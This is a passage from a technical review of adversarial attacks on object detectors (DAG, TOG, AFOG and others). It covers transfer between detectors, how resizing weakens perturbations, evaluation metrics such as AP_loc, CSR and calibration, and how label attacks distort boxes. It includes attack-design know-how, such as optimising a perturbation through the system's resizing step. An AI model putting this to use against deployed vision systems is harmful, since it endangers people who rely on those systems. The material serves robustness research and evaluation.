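The SSD results are surprising given those of Xie and colleagues, because SSD also has a VGG-16 backbone. Chow and colleagues conclude that a common backbone doesn't guarantee transfer. But their Faster R-CNN takes images of 600 by 600 pixels and SSD300 takes only 300 by 300, so the attacked image has to be shrunk before SSD can process it. In another experiment, which shows how much resizing matters, they computed perturbations at 600 by 600, resized the images, and gave them back to the same Faster R-CNN. The table includes their own attack, TOG, for comparison.

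| Image size | Clean mAP | mAP after DAG | mAP after TOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 300 | 65.33 | 62.89 | 50.15 |
| 400 × 400 | 67.85 | 59.82 | 29.50 |
| 500 × 500 | 68.00 | 46.58 | 15.07 |
| 600 × 600 | 67.37 | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| 700 × 700 | 67.91 | 30.96 | 6.84 |
| 800 × 800 | 67.76 | 13.75 | 3.86 |

(The unresized DAG score is 2.84 in this experiment and 3.56 in their others. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter here.)

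Halving the width and height of the image removes nearly all of DAG's effect, even on the network that DAG attacked. Enlarging the image weakens the attack less. Chow and colleagues resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each new pixel from the closest old one, after finding that it preserved the perturbation better than other methods. Halving both dimensions this way discards three in every four pixels, while enlarging the image keeps them all and duplicates some. Methods that average neighbouring pixels, which are common in practice, would presumably weaken DAG further.

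TOG remains much more effective than DAG after images are resized, probably in part because its perturbation is about 30 times as large by the L2 norm. But perturbation size can't be the whole explanation. RAP, an attack on the region proposal network, also makes larger changes than DAG, yet the detector scored above 50 under RAP at every image size except the original.

Resizing may also explain why TOG transfers better from detectors with smaller inputs to those with larger inputs than the reverse. Images made on SSD300, which must be enlarged for SSD512, lowered that detector's accuracy from 79.83 to 38.79. Images made on SSD512, which must be shrunk for SSD300, lowered accuracy only from 76.11 to 58.00. Likewise, images made on SSD512 lowered the 600-pixel Faster R-CNN to 35.98, but those made on Faster R-CNN barely affected either SSD. A poor transfer score can therefore reflect differences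 in input size as well as differences between networks, and DAG's scores are especially prone to this effect because its changes are very small.

### What a larger perturbation buys

DAG may transfer poorly because its perturbations are so small, in which case larger ones should help. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, ran DAG on YOLOv3 for ten rounds and allowed changes of up to 16 grey levels. They then tested eight other detectors on the 5,000 attacked COCO images. On COCO's stricter accuracy scale, YOLOv3 fell from 33.4 to 0.6, Faster R-CNN from 40.7 to 23.4, and EfficientDet, the most accurate of the eight, from 53.9 to 40.6. These losses are much larger than those in the earlier transfer tests.

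Chen and colleagues also ran a control in which they resized the images and added random noise instead of an attack. This lowered Faster R-CNN to 31.6 and EfficientDet to 48.6, and across the eight detectors it reproduced between 40% and 53% of the drop that DAG caused. The noise had a standard deviation of 9 grey levels, larger than the typical change in Chen and colleagues' own attack (about 6.5), so the control may exaggerate how much of DAG's effect is ordinary degradation. Still, it lowered accuracy far more than the shuffled perturbations of 2017, which lowered it by less than half a point. With a budget of 16 grey levels, a good part of what looks like transfer may be due to lower image quality.

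Choosing a better target makes an attack more effective at the same budget. Chen and colleagues' attack, RAD, distorts the relevance map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to a detection. These maps look similar across detectors, so distorting one detector's map is likely to affect others. RAD lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy to 17.0 and EfficientDet's to 35.0.

### The 2026 benchmark

In February 2026, Winter and colleagues compared newer attacks on a common set of detectors. They did not test DAG, but their results show how far the same limits apply to its successors.

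They first tried TOG on two versions of YOLOv3. It lowered the accuracy of the version in TOG's own code from 78.72 to 1.88, but that of the version in the widely used MMDetection library only from 75.84 to 59.47. The two share an architecture, but their weights differ and their software may prepare images differently. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the gap. It does show that a test on one copy of YOLOv3 isn't enough to conclude that YOLOv3 in general is vulnerable to TOG, and that detectors with the same architecture can respond to an attack more differently than the ZFNet results suggested.

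In the main benchmark, every detector was trained on COCO and tested on VOC 2007, and each attack was measured by the share of the detector's clean mAP it removed. The next table covers YOLOX, a newer one-stage detector, and DETR and DINO, which are transformer detectors. None of the three was used to make the perturbations.

| Attack, and the model it used | YOLOX | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
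| CAA, on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | 10.6% | 54.7% | 3.8% |
| EBAD, on YOLOv3 | 12.1% | 53.9% | 4.5% |
| Phantom Sponges, on YOLOv3 | 19.1% | 18.4% | 2.3% |
| OSFD, on YOLOv3 | 84.3% | 89.5% | 27.3% |
| OSFD, on Faster R-CNN | 70.2% | 93.4% | 15.4% |
| OSFD, on Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone | 76.1% | 89.8% | 40.2% |

CAA and EBAD, which try to cause wrong labels as DAG does, had little effect on DINO even at a strength setting of 30 grey levels. Only OSFD, which distorts the features inside the backbone, greatly reduced DINO's accuracy. The paper's text gives the reduction as 27.3%, but its table shows reductions of up to 40.2%, which would lower accuracy from 89.6 to about 54.

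Winter and colleagues describe a gap between convolutional networks and transformers. DETR's results don't fit this well, since it is also a transformer detector and OSFD removed about 90% of its score. But DETR has a convolutional backbone, ResNet-50, the same as the Faster R-CNN in the benchmark, while DINO's backbone, Swin-L, is a transformer. OSFD hurt DINO most when it used the only source model with a backbone from the same family, the smaller Swin-T. This agrees with what Xie and colleagues found in 2017, that the backbone predicted transfer better than the task did. But DINO is also the most accurate detector in the comparison, and its backbone is much larger than the others, so the benchmark can't show which of these differences protects it.

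### Direct attacks on transformer detectors

That benchmark did not test perturbations computed on DINO itself. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that newer detectors may look better partly because they were never among the source models. The 2017 results show how misleading this can be. Perturbations computed on ZFNet lower the accuracy of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN only from 69.14 to 66.01 points, but perturbations computed directly on that detector lower it to 5.92.

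The closest work to DAG on a transformer detector is *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024). They attacked four variants of DETR with standard methods from image classification, including FGSM and PGD, using only the class loss. FGSM changes the image in a single step that raises the loss. PGD takes many such steps and, after each one, brings the total change back within a limit.

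On COCO, one FGSM step of 13 grey levels lowered the accuracy of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.0 to 29.3. Ten rounds of PGD, with every change kept within 10 grey levels, lowered it to 9.5 or less. On KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car, PGD lowered the same model's accuracy from 37.8 to 4.4 or less. So attacks on class labels can work on DETR even though it has no anchors or proposals.

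Nazeri and colleagues also measured the transfer rate, which is the accuracy drop on the target model divided by the drop on the source. PGD's rate on COCO was 94% to 109% between DETR variants. A rate above 100% means that the target lost more than the source. The rate was only a little over 50% when the target was a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. They call this limited, but it is far more than DAG achieved between backbones in 2017. The PGD perturbations are much larger, and the DETR variants and this Faster R-CNN have backbones from the same family.

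*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) includes DINO. Its attack, AFOG, keeps two arrays the size of the image. The first is the perturbation, which starts as random noise. The second is an attention map, which starts at 1 everywhere and sets the strength of each part of the perturbation.

AFOG runs for ten rounds. In each round, it multiplies the perturbation by the attention map value by value, adds the result to the image, and clips every change to the budget of 8 grey levels. A perturbation of 6 with an attention value of 1.2 becomes a change of 7.2. With an attention value of 1.5 it would become 9, which AFOG cuts to 8. The attack then computes the gradient of a loss with a box term and a class term. It moves the perturbation by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and changes the attention map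 in proportion to a normalised gradient.

Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG directly on twelve detectors, including several versions of DINO with different backbones. They also tested a variant, AFOG-V, that tries to make every object disappear. These are some of the scores on COCO:

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP after AFOG | mAP after AFOG-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
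| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 |

DINO with Swin-L, the combination that resisted most transferred attacks in the 2026 benchmark, loses 87% of its score to AFOG and 96% to AFOG-V. The benchmark and the AFOG tests used different software and images, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. DINO is much easier to attack with access to its weights than with perturbations made on another model. DETA shows a similar but smaller contrast, keeping 25.6 points under the general attack but only 3.7 under an attack that uses a different loss.

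Removing AFOG's attention map weakened the attack by 15% on average and by 31% at most, so most of the attack's effect comes from repeated gradient steps, as it did for PGD on DETR. AFOG failed most often because the main subject of the picture, such as a person, stayed detectable. Its average change to the image is about 4.4 grey levels, more than ten times DAG's typical change.

For comparison, Yahn and colleagues list DAG scores of 28.6 on DETR and 50.7 on a Swin detector, taken from an earlier paper. The perturbations were generated on another model and then applied to these detectors, with a budget twice as large as AFOG's. The scores therefore measure how well DAG's perturbations transfer, and give little indication of how DAG would perform if run directly on those detectors.

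Like DAG, AFOG weakens when the attacked image is resized. Winter and colleagues tested it with a budget of 30 grey levels on DETR, which had a clean mAP of 80.3 on VOC 2007 in their benchmark. AFOG resizes the image before it computes the perturbation, and at that size the attack lowered mAP to 13.23. Resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised mAP to 66.56, about 14 points below the clean score, and so removed about four fifths of the attack's effect.

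The direct scores therefore apply to an attacker who can insert the image after the detector's software has resized it. Someone who can only supply a file or stand in front of a camera has a harder task but may still succeed, because common resizing methods are weighted averages of pixels, and backpropagation can run through them. An attacker who knows how the system resizes its images could include that step in every round and search for a perturbation that still works after resizing. The published versions of DAG and AFOG don't do this.

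## How damage to labels, boxes and confidence is measured separately

Because mAP mixes labels, boxes and ranking, finding out which of them an attack has damaged takes other measures.

### AP_loc and CSR

Winter and colleagues use two additional scores, inspired by earlier work on why detectors make mistakes on ordinary images. One of them, AP_loc, is mAP computed after merging all object classes into one. A box labelled "bus" around a car then counts as correct if it overlaps the car enough. AP_loc falls when the detector misses objects, and it can also fall when the detector reports objects that aren't there.

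The other score is the classification success ratio:

CSR = (true objects found with the right label) / (all true objects).

For each true object, the evaluator takes the highest-confidence box whose IoU with the object is above a threshold (0.5 in these tests) and checks its label. The object counts as a failure if the label is wrong or if no box passes the threshold.

Both scores pool all the objects in the test set, while mAP gives every class the same weight. Suppose a set contains 90 people and 10 trains, and an attack makes the detector label every train a "bus". CSR falls to 0.90, but mAP over the two classes falls to 0.50. An attack that mainly affects rare classes will therefore lower mAP more than CSR.

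### A test set of ten cars

In a hypothetical test set containing ten cars and no other objects, the detector finds all ten cars on the clean images, each with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.9, and raises no false alarms. The table gives the scores after different kinds of damage, all measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Change to the output | mAP | CSR | AP_loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
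| five cars relabelled "bus" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| five cars erased | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| every box shrunk, from IoU 0.9 to 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| five cars invented, with scores of 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| five cars invented, with scores of 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| every score lowered from 0.9 to 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(With half the cars found and no false alarms, precision is 1 at six of the eleven recall levels, and 6/11 is 0.55. The set contains no real buses, so "bus" has no AP of its own and mAP is simply the AP for cars.)

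Relabelling five cars and erasing five cars give the same mAP and the same CSR, and only AP_loc differs. So CSR does not measure labelling alone. Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of localisation failures, but they also equate it with recall pooled over all classes, which falls whenever the detector misses an object.

An easy fix is to divide CSR by the share of objects that have a well-placed box, whatever its label. This gives the share of found objects with the right label. The result is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 when the attack relabels five cars, and 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 when it erases them.

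At an IoU threshold of 0.5, AP_loc mostly measures whether the detector finds objects, and only slightly how tightly the boxes fit. If every box shrinks so that its IoU drops from 0.9 to 0.55, the boxes are much less accurate, but all three scores stay at 1.00.

AP_loc also reflects false alarms, but only those that rank above at least one correct detection. Five invented cars with scores of 0.95 lower it to 0.67, while five with scores of 0.80 leave it unchanged, because the detector has already found every real car by that point. In Winter and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3, one attack, OSFD, left a CSR of 25.6 and an AP_loc of only 5.2. At least a quarter of the objects still had a well-placed box with the right label, so missing objects can't account for such a low AP_loc, and false alarms must have caused much of the drop.

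An attack can also leave one object with two labels. If it adds a "bus" box on top of an intact "car" box, NMS usually keeps both because it usually runs on each class separately. After the classes are merged, one box is a duplicate and counts as a false alarm, unless the evaluator runs NMS again. CSR is based on the higher-scoring box, so the car can count as a failure even though ordinary recall would count it as found.

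(Anyone who uses the published figures should also know that FCOS and Mask R-CNN have identical AP_loc and CSR values throughout, although their mAP differs. The row probably belongs to FCOS. For every other detector the clean AP_loc is slightly above the clean mAP, but for Mask R-CNN it would be five points below.)

### Counting missing, invented and relabelled objects

Chow and colleagues compute a separate attack success rate for each kind of failure. They compare the detector's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean image, not with the annotations.

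- For vanishing, the rate is the share of clean detections that no box on the attacked image overlaps sufficiently.
- For mislabelling, it is the share of clean detections that some box on the attacked image overlaps sufficiently while carrying the label the attacker chose.
- For fabrication, it is the share of images on which the detector reports more boxes than before.

Unlike CSR, these rates distinguish relabelled objects from erased ones. Relabelling five of the ten cars as buses gives a vanishing rate of 0 and, if "bus" was the attacker's chosen label, a mislabelling rate of 0.5. Erasing five cars gives a vanishing rate of 0.5 and a mislabelling rate of 0.

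Because the clean output is the reference, an attack gets no credit for objects the detector would have missed anyway, but it does get credit for removing a false alarm, even though that improves the output. The fabrication rate is the crudest of the three because it compares only the total number of detections. If an attack erases three cars and adds two false ones, the total falls and the image doesn't count. An image with one extra duplicate box counts as much as one with a hundred false pedestrians.

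Other papers define "success rate" or "fooling rate" differently. Winter and colleagues point out that EBAD's rate is the share of images in which the chosen object gets the chosen label at an IoU above 0.3, while another attack, ASC, uses an IoU of 0.5 and a score threshold that varies with the detector. For DPAttack, an image counts as a success only if every box disappears. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, left fooling rates out of their experiments because the definitions vary.

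"False positive rate" has two meanings. Winter and colleagues use it for the share of a detector's predictions that are false. Nguyen and colleagues divide false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives, as in medical testing. But a detector has no well-defined number of true negatives, because almost any rectangle of empty road would count as one.

For video, *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) divides the number of boxes on the attacked clip by the number on the clean one. A ratio of 0 means every box has gone, and a ratio above 1 means the attack has added boxes. A ratio of 1 could mean no damage, or that five people were lost and five invented. The paper's second measure adds up the IoU of every clean box with every attacked box in a frame. This helps with the ambiguity, but a crowded frame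 starts from a higher total than an empty one, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing attacks on the same clip.

### How tightly the boxes fit

The simplest way to detect loose boxes is to raise the IoU threshold. In the ten-car example, shrinking every box to an IoU of 0.55 leaves AP_loc at 1.00 with a threshold of 0.5 but reduces it to 0 with a threshold of 0.75. Averaged over COCO's ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, AP_loc falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Ordinary mAP at 0.75 would fall too, but it would also fall if the attack changed the labels. Merging the classes before computing AP rules out label changes as the cause.

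Papers use "AP" and "mAP" differently, so a reader has to check which threshold each score uses. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for an average over several thresholds and call the score at a single threshold "AP". Under that definition, the score Winter and colleagues call mAP is an AP, because it uses a single threshold. Nguyen and colleagues may not have followed their own definition. They report a clean mAP of 52.8 for YOLOv3 on COCO, which looks like a score at a threshold of 0.5, since Chen and colleagues reported 33.4 when averaging over several thresholds.

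Thresholds still turn a gradual change into a pass or a fail. A finer method follows each object from the clean image to the attacked one. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that has to find the screws in used laptops. It creates its perturbations with an evolutionary search instead of the gradients DAG uses. The search places a soft-edged coloured spot on or near the objects and optimises it to do as much harm as possible while staying small and faint.

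One way to measure damage to boxes and confidence separately is to find, for each true object, the box of the right class with the highest IoU, and compare its IoU and confidence with the values on the clean image. A change of more than 0.05 in either one counts as a violation, even if the detection is still correct. In one example, a screw's IoU drops from 0.92 to 0.78. An accuracy score with an IoU threshold of 0.5 or 0.75 would not register this drop.

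Among perturbations that caused no outright failure, the detector trained only on black screws had confidence violations in 17.8% of cases and box violations in 10.5%. A second detector, also trained to recognise places without a screw, had confidence violations in 9.8% of cases and box violations in 17.5%. Its confidence scores were therefore more stable than the first detector's but its boxes were less stable, a difference that a single robustness figure would not have shown.

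The search uses averages over all objects, which are harder to interpret. If no box of the right class exists, the object's IoU counts as 0. For the ten cars, either relabelling five or erasing five would lower the average IoU from 0.9 to 0.45, although no box has moved. Shrinking every box would lower it only to 0.55. To measure placement alone, an evaluator should match boxes to objects by position, ignore the labels, and average the change in IoU over the objects found in both images. The evaluator should also report how many objects were lost, since the hardest objects probably disappear first and can then no longer add a bad box to the average.

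### Confidence and calibration

AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so lowering all ten scores from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves every value in the table row at 1.00. But a system that ignores detections below 0.6 would then report no cars.

Confidence can mean either the score the detector reports for its predicted class or the probability it assigns to the true class. When an attack changes a car's label to "bus", the reported score may stay at 0.9 while the probability of "car" drops to 0.05. The reported score matters for software that uses the detections, while the true-class probability shows how much the attack has weakened the correct classification, including for objects that still have the right label.

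Calibration is a separate question: do the scores match the share of detections that are correct? Of all the detections with a score near 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts the detections into bins by score and computes

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |precision in bin b − average score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of detections in the bin and N is the total.

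In the clean case, all ten detections are correct and score 0.9, so the error is 0.10 because the scores are slightly too low. Relabelling five detections at the same score lowers precision to 0.5 and raises the error to 0.40. Lowering every score to 0.5 instead, with the labels still correct, raises the error to 0.50. Adding the five false cars with scores of 0.80, which did not change any of the accuracy measures, raises it to (10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.8) / 15, or 0.33.

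Erasing five cars, however, leaves the calibration error at 0.10, because it covers only reported detections. A detector that reports nothing has no calibration error to measure. The error also depends on the IoU threshold for counting a detection as correct. With every box shrunk to an IoU of 0.55, the error is 0.10 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.90 at 0.75. Calibration error is therefore useful only alongside a measure of missing objects and a stated IoU threshold. Winter and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include calibration error, so their results can't show whether attacked detectors become overconfident.

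### What the perturbation costs

An attack's published budget doesn't reliably indicate how much it changes the image. In EBAD, ε caps the L-infinity norm of the finished perturbation, while in CAA it caps only each step. Winter and colleagues measured how much the attacks changed the VOC 2007 test images, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Stated ε | L-infinity | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
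| EBAD | 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | 70 (for L2) | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

CAA and EBAD both state an ε of 10, but CAA's largest change is more than four times EBAD's, so attacks reported with the same ε may be quite different.

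Even when measured correctly, the L-infinity norm is a poor guide to what a person sees, because it depends only on the largest single change. The L2 norm takes every change into account. Some papers use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which gives essentially the same information in decibels. Chow and colleagues also report L0, the share of pixels that change, which was 49% for DAG and 98% for TOG on the same detector.

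SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images by brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical. Unlike L2, it takes account of where a change falls. Take a patch with an average value of 100 and add random noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the patch is smooth, with a standard deviation of 10 itself, the contrast and pattern part of SSIM falls to about 0.67. If the patch is heavily textured, with a standard deviation of 50, it falls only to 0.98. Brightening the patch evenly by 10 gives an SSIM of about 0.995. All three changes have the same L2 norm. (These figures leave out two small constants in the formula that prevent division by zero.)

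LPIPS passes both images through a neural network trained to classify photographs, here AlexNet, and measures the distance between the resulting features. Lower values mean more similar images. Winter and colleagues prefer it because earlier research found that such distances agree better with human judgements. In their own examples, they found perturbations hardly visible when the average LPIPS was below 0.2 and clearly visible when it was above 0.3, but they did not test these limits with viewers.

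Their main example is OSFD, which has the lowest L-infinity norm in the table, 7, but a higher LPIPS than EBAD, whose L-infinity norm is 10. (The text gives OSFD's LPIPS as 0.19 and the table as 0.20.) OSFD complicates this comparison by resizing the image. They measured L-infinity at the attack's own size but the other three quantities after resizing back. A VOC photograph has at most 500 by 500 pixels, or 750,000 colour values. If none of these values changed by more than 7, the L2 norm could not exceed 7 × √750,000, which is about 6,060. The measured L2 norm is 8,256, so some of the difference between the two images must come from the resizing, which probably contributes to the LPIPS too.

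Comparing CAA at 30 with EBAD at 50 supports the same point without that problem. CAA has a larger L-infinity norm but half the LPIPS. Winter and colleagues add that L2 follows LPIPS more closely and might make a better limit. L2 does generally follow LPIPS more closely, although Phantom Sponges has a higher L2 and a lower LPIPS than CAA at 30.

LPIPS also calls for some caution. A neural network computes it, so a perturbation designed to disturb a network's features, as OSFD's is, might raise the score more than the visible change would justify. The score also varies widely between images. For CAA at 30, the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so an attack that is visible on average may be hard to see in many photographs.

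### What a sound test needs

A test with one attack can rank detectors in the wrong order. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to make perturbations on each of seven detectors, then tested them on all seven. YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone lost 43% of its accuracy to perturbations made on itself, the most of any detector, but an average of only 4% to perturbations made on the other six, the least of any. A test should therefore include attacks made with the detector's weights and attacks made without them, and these should target different parts of the output.

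Each attack also needs enough rounds to converge. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 10 rounds, and DPatch, which adds a visible patch to the image, removed just 6% of Faster R-CNN's accuracy. Its inventors ran it for between 1,000 and 20,000 rounds. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit low because a defender might notice repeated queries. That makes sense for an attacker who has to query someone else's system, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can run any number of rounds in private. DAG takes more than 40 rounds on average, so it would also stop far too early under such a limit.

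More rounds don't always lower mAP further. EBAD reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy by 24% after one round and by 22% after ten, possibly because it optimises for wrong labels rather than for lower mAP. To check convergence, one can plot the quantity that the attack optimises after each round and stop when the curve is flat.

The evaluator should state the budget's norm, its scale and the image size at which it applies, and should measure the finished perturbation instead of assuming it matches the setting. Testing several budgets also helps. In the segmentation experiments of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a pair of large robustness benchmarks, attacks with a limit of 8 grey levels drove almost every model's score close to zero, which made the models hard to compare.

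A defended detector has to be attacked with new perturbations computed against it, with any clean-up step included in the gradient calculation. Reusing old perturbations tests only whether they transfer, and can make the detector look much more robust than it is, as Xie and colleagues' results showed.

Finally, the test needs a stated score threshold, below which a detection doesn't count, because CSR, the success rates and calibration error all depend on it. With every score lowered to 0.5, the ten cars give a CSR of 1.0 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0 at a threshold of 0.6. Winter and colleagues state their IoU threshold but no score threshold, so their CSR doesn't show what a system with a strict cut-off would still detect. The natural choice is the deployed system's threshold, fixed on clean images before the attack begins.

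### DetecBench

DetecBench, the object detection half of that pair, covers 61 detectors in 4,087 evaluations, far more detectors than Winter and colleagues' benchmark. It uses three general-purpose attacks, FGSM, PGD and BIM. (BIM is like PGD but starts from the clean image instead of a random point near it.) It also applies 25 ordinary kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog.

Its main score for resistance to attack is the lowest mAP that a detector reaches under BIM or PGD, each run for 20 rounds. A similar score takes the lowest mAP under any ordinary damage. Detectors that are more accurate on clean images also tend to do better under ordinary damage, but the paper first reports a weak positive correlation between clean accuracy and resistance to attack and later says there is none. Taking the minimum also hides differences between detectors under ordinary damage, because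 nearly all of them do very badly under a few realistic forms of motion blur and fog and so score low, however well they handle the other kinds.

DetecBench leaves out attacks designed for detectors, including DAG. Its developers wanted attacks that run on every architecture without changes, and argue that these are enough because they want to compare detectors, not measure their absolute scores. But the ranking can depend on the attack. In Yahn and colleagues' tests, DETA kept more accuracy than DINO with an EVA backbone under the general version of AFOG, but slightly less under the version that erases objects. DetecBench's developers acknowledge that general attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection, and plan to add specialised ones. They also lacked the computing power to attack Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors in the collection.

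The benchmark has no counterpart to AP_loc or CSR. The reason given for using mAP alone is that, on COCO, it agrees closely with its separate versions for small, medium and large objects. All of these scores mix labels, boxes and ranking in the same way, so readers can't tell from their agreement which of the three has failed. The comparison also covers only clean images, fog and low light. Object size may matter more under attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that older detectors lost 10 to 20 percentage points more of their accuracy on small objects than on larger ones.

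## How an attack on labels also damages boxes and confidence

DAG attacks only class scores, and Xie and colleagues reported its effect on detectors only as mAP. Their mIOU figures measure how accurately segmentation networks label pixels, not how well boxes fit. No published work appears to measure box IoU or confidence scores under DAG, so the argument that DAG damages boxes and confidence is based on how detectors work and on experiments with other attacks.

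### Unsure or confidently wrong

An attack on labels can make a detector assign low probabilities to every class or a high probability to the wrong one. A system that ignores detections below a certain score would discard the low-scoring detection and act on the high-scoring one.

DAG stops targeting a proposal once any wrong class has the highest score, however narrowly, which seems to favour low-confidence detections. But the proposal's scores can keep changing after that. In an invented example, a proposal covers a pedestrian and has "chair" as its wrong label. The raw score for background stays at 2, and the other 18 PASCAL VOC classes score 0.

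| Stage | Raw score, person | Raw score, chair | Probability of person | Probability of chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Just after the label changes | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| End of the attack | 1.9 | 6.1 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

After the label changes, DAG no longer targets this proposal, but it still attacks neighbouring proposals on the same pedestrian. These have the same wrong target label and use many of the same feature-map cells, so the pixel changes that push them towards "chair" probably push this proposal further in that direction too.

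NMS makes a high score even more likely, because proposals that have only just changed label rarely outscore the other "chair" boxes around them. The box it keeps may also fit badly. Proposals that barely counted as "person" to begin with, perhaps because they cut off half the body, need the smallest perturbation to change label. They probably change early, which leaves the most rounds for their "chair" scores to rise further.

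The very low mAP after DAG, which Xie and colleagues measured at 2 to 6 points, is indirect evidence that the probability of the true class probably falls well beyond the point where the label changes on most objects. Faster R-CNN can report one proposal under several labels if each scores above the threshold. Just after the label changes, it could report the example as a chair at 0.45 and a person at 0.37, and the person would still count as a correct detection. If most objects ended up like this, many correct detections would survive lower in the ranking, and mAP would probably stay well above the measured range. Even so, no single wrong class has to reach a high probability, since the probability lost by the true class could be spread over several others.

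In detectors such as YOLOv3, the confidence score is the class probability multiplied by an objectness score. An attack that changes only the label can leave objectness high, which raises the confidence score of the wrong label. For example, if objectness is 0.95 and the wrong label "chair" has a probability of 0.93, the detector reports a chair with a confidence of 0.88.

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) shows examples in which a standard SSD under attack locates the wrong object with high confidence. These are illustrations rather than averages over a test set, but such averages can be collected. According to Winter and colleagues, the evaluation of Pick-Object Attack, which changes the label of one chosen object, measured the average confidence of both the true class and the wrong one. That attack was run on Faster R-CNN, as DAG was, so the same measurement should work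 for DAG.

### A new label can select a different box

Faster R-CNN predicts a separate box correction for each class, so changing a label from "person" to "chair" also switches the detector to the "chair" box. During training, the box loss for each proposal uses only the correction for the true class. The "chair" correction is therefore trained only on chairs, and there is little reason to expect it to fit a person well.

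Suppose a proposal is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the pedestrian's true box is 40 by 100 with the same centre. The "person" correction narrows the proposal to 40 pixels, which matches the true box exactly. Chairs are usually squatter than people, so the "chair" correction might produce a box 55 pixels wide and 70 tall. That box shares 2,800 square pixels with the true one, and together they cover 5,050, so the IoU is 0.55. The perturbation has changed only the class scores, and the detector still computes the accurate "person" box but discards it because its score is now too low.

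A new label can move a candidate's rectangle only in detectors with a separate correction for each class, such as the Faster R-CNN models that Xie and colleagues attacked. The original R-FCN uses one correction for all classes, SSD and YOLO predict one rectangle per candidate, and DETR predicts one per query, so a new label leaves the rectangle in place.

The size of the effect is an open question, but it would be easy to measure without an attack. A researcher could take ordinary photographs, compute the rectangle that each class would give to the same proposal, and compare how much each rectangle overlaps the true object, measured by IoU.

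### A worse-fitting box can survive duplicate removal

In detectors that use NMS, class scores also determine which boxes survive it. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. Box A covers the top 85 pixels and has an IoU of 0.85 with the true box. Box B covers only the top 55, from the head to about the waist, and has an IoU of 0.55. The IoU between A and B is 55/85, or 0.65, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only one of them if they have the same label.

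An attack then relabels A as a chair. To keep the example simple, A has the same coordinates under both labels, and the score of B doesn't change.

| Candidate | IoU with the pedestrian | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as "person" | 0.85 | 0.92, kept | 0.06, deleted |
| A as "chair" | 0.85 | 0.01, below the score threshold | 0.88, kept |
| B as "person" | 0.55 | 0.35, deleted | 0.35, kept |

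On the clean image, non-maximum suppression keeps box A and removes box B. On the attacked image, B has the higher "person" score, so non-maximum suppression removes the "person" version of A. The best remaining "person" box has an IoU of 0.55 and a score of 0.35, although no box coordinates have changed.

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, box B still counts as a correct detection. If this is the only pedestrian in the test set, AP for "person" stays at 1.00. At a threshold of 0.75, the pedestrian counts as missed and B as a false alarm, so AP falls to 0. COCO's AP, averaged over ten IoU thresholds, falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A system that ignores detections with confidence below 0.5 would report a chair and no person.

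Measuring boxes and labels separately gives a different picture. AP_loc, which ignores labels, stays at 1.00 at both thresholds because the "chair" box fits the pedestrian well and ranks first. CSR, which checks the label of the highest-scoring box on each object, falls from 1 to 0. Whether the attack has damaged the box therefore depends on the software using it. Software that avoids any obstacle still has a good box, while software that tracks only people has a poor one.

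A box like B could remain after DAG runs, because a proposal that scores 0.35 for "person" and 0.60 for "background" starts outside the active set. B's "person" score would probably still fall somewhat, since B covers many of the same pixels as A.

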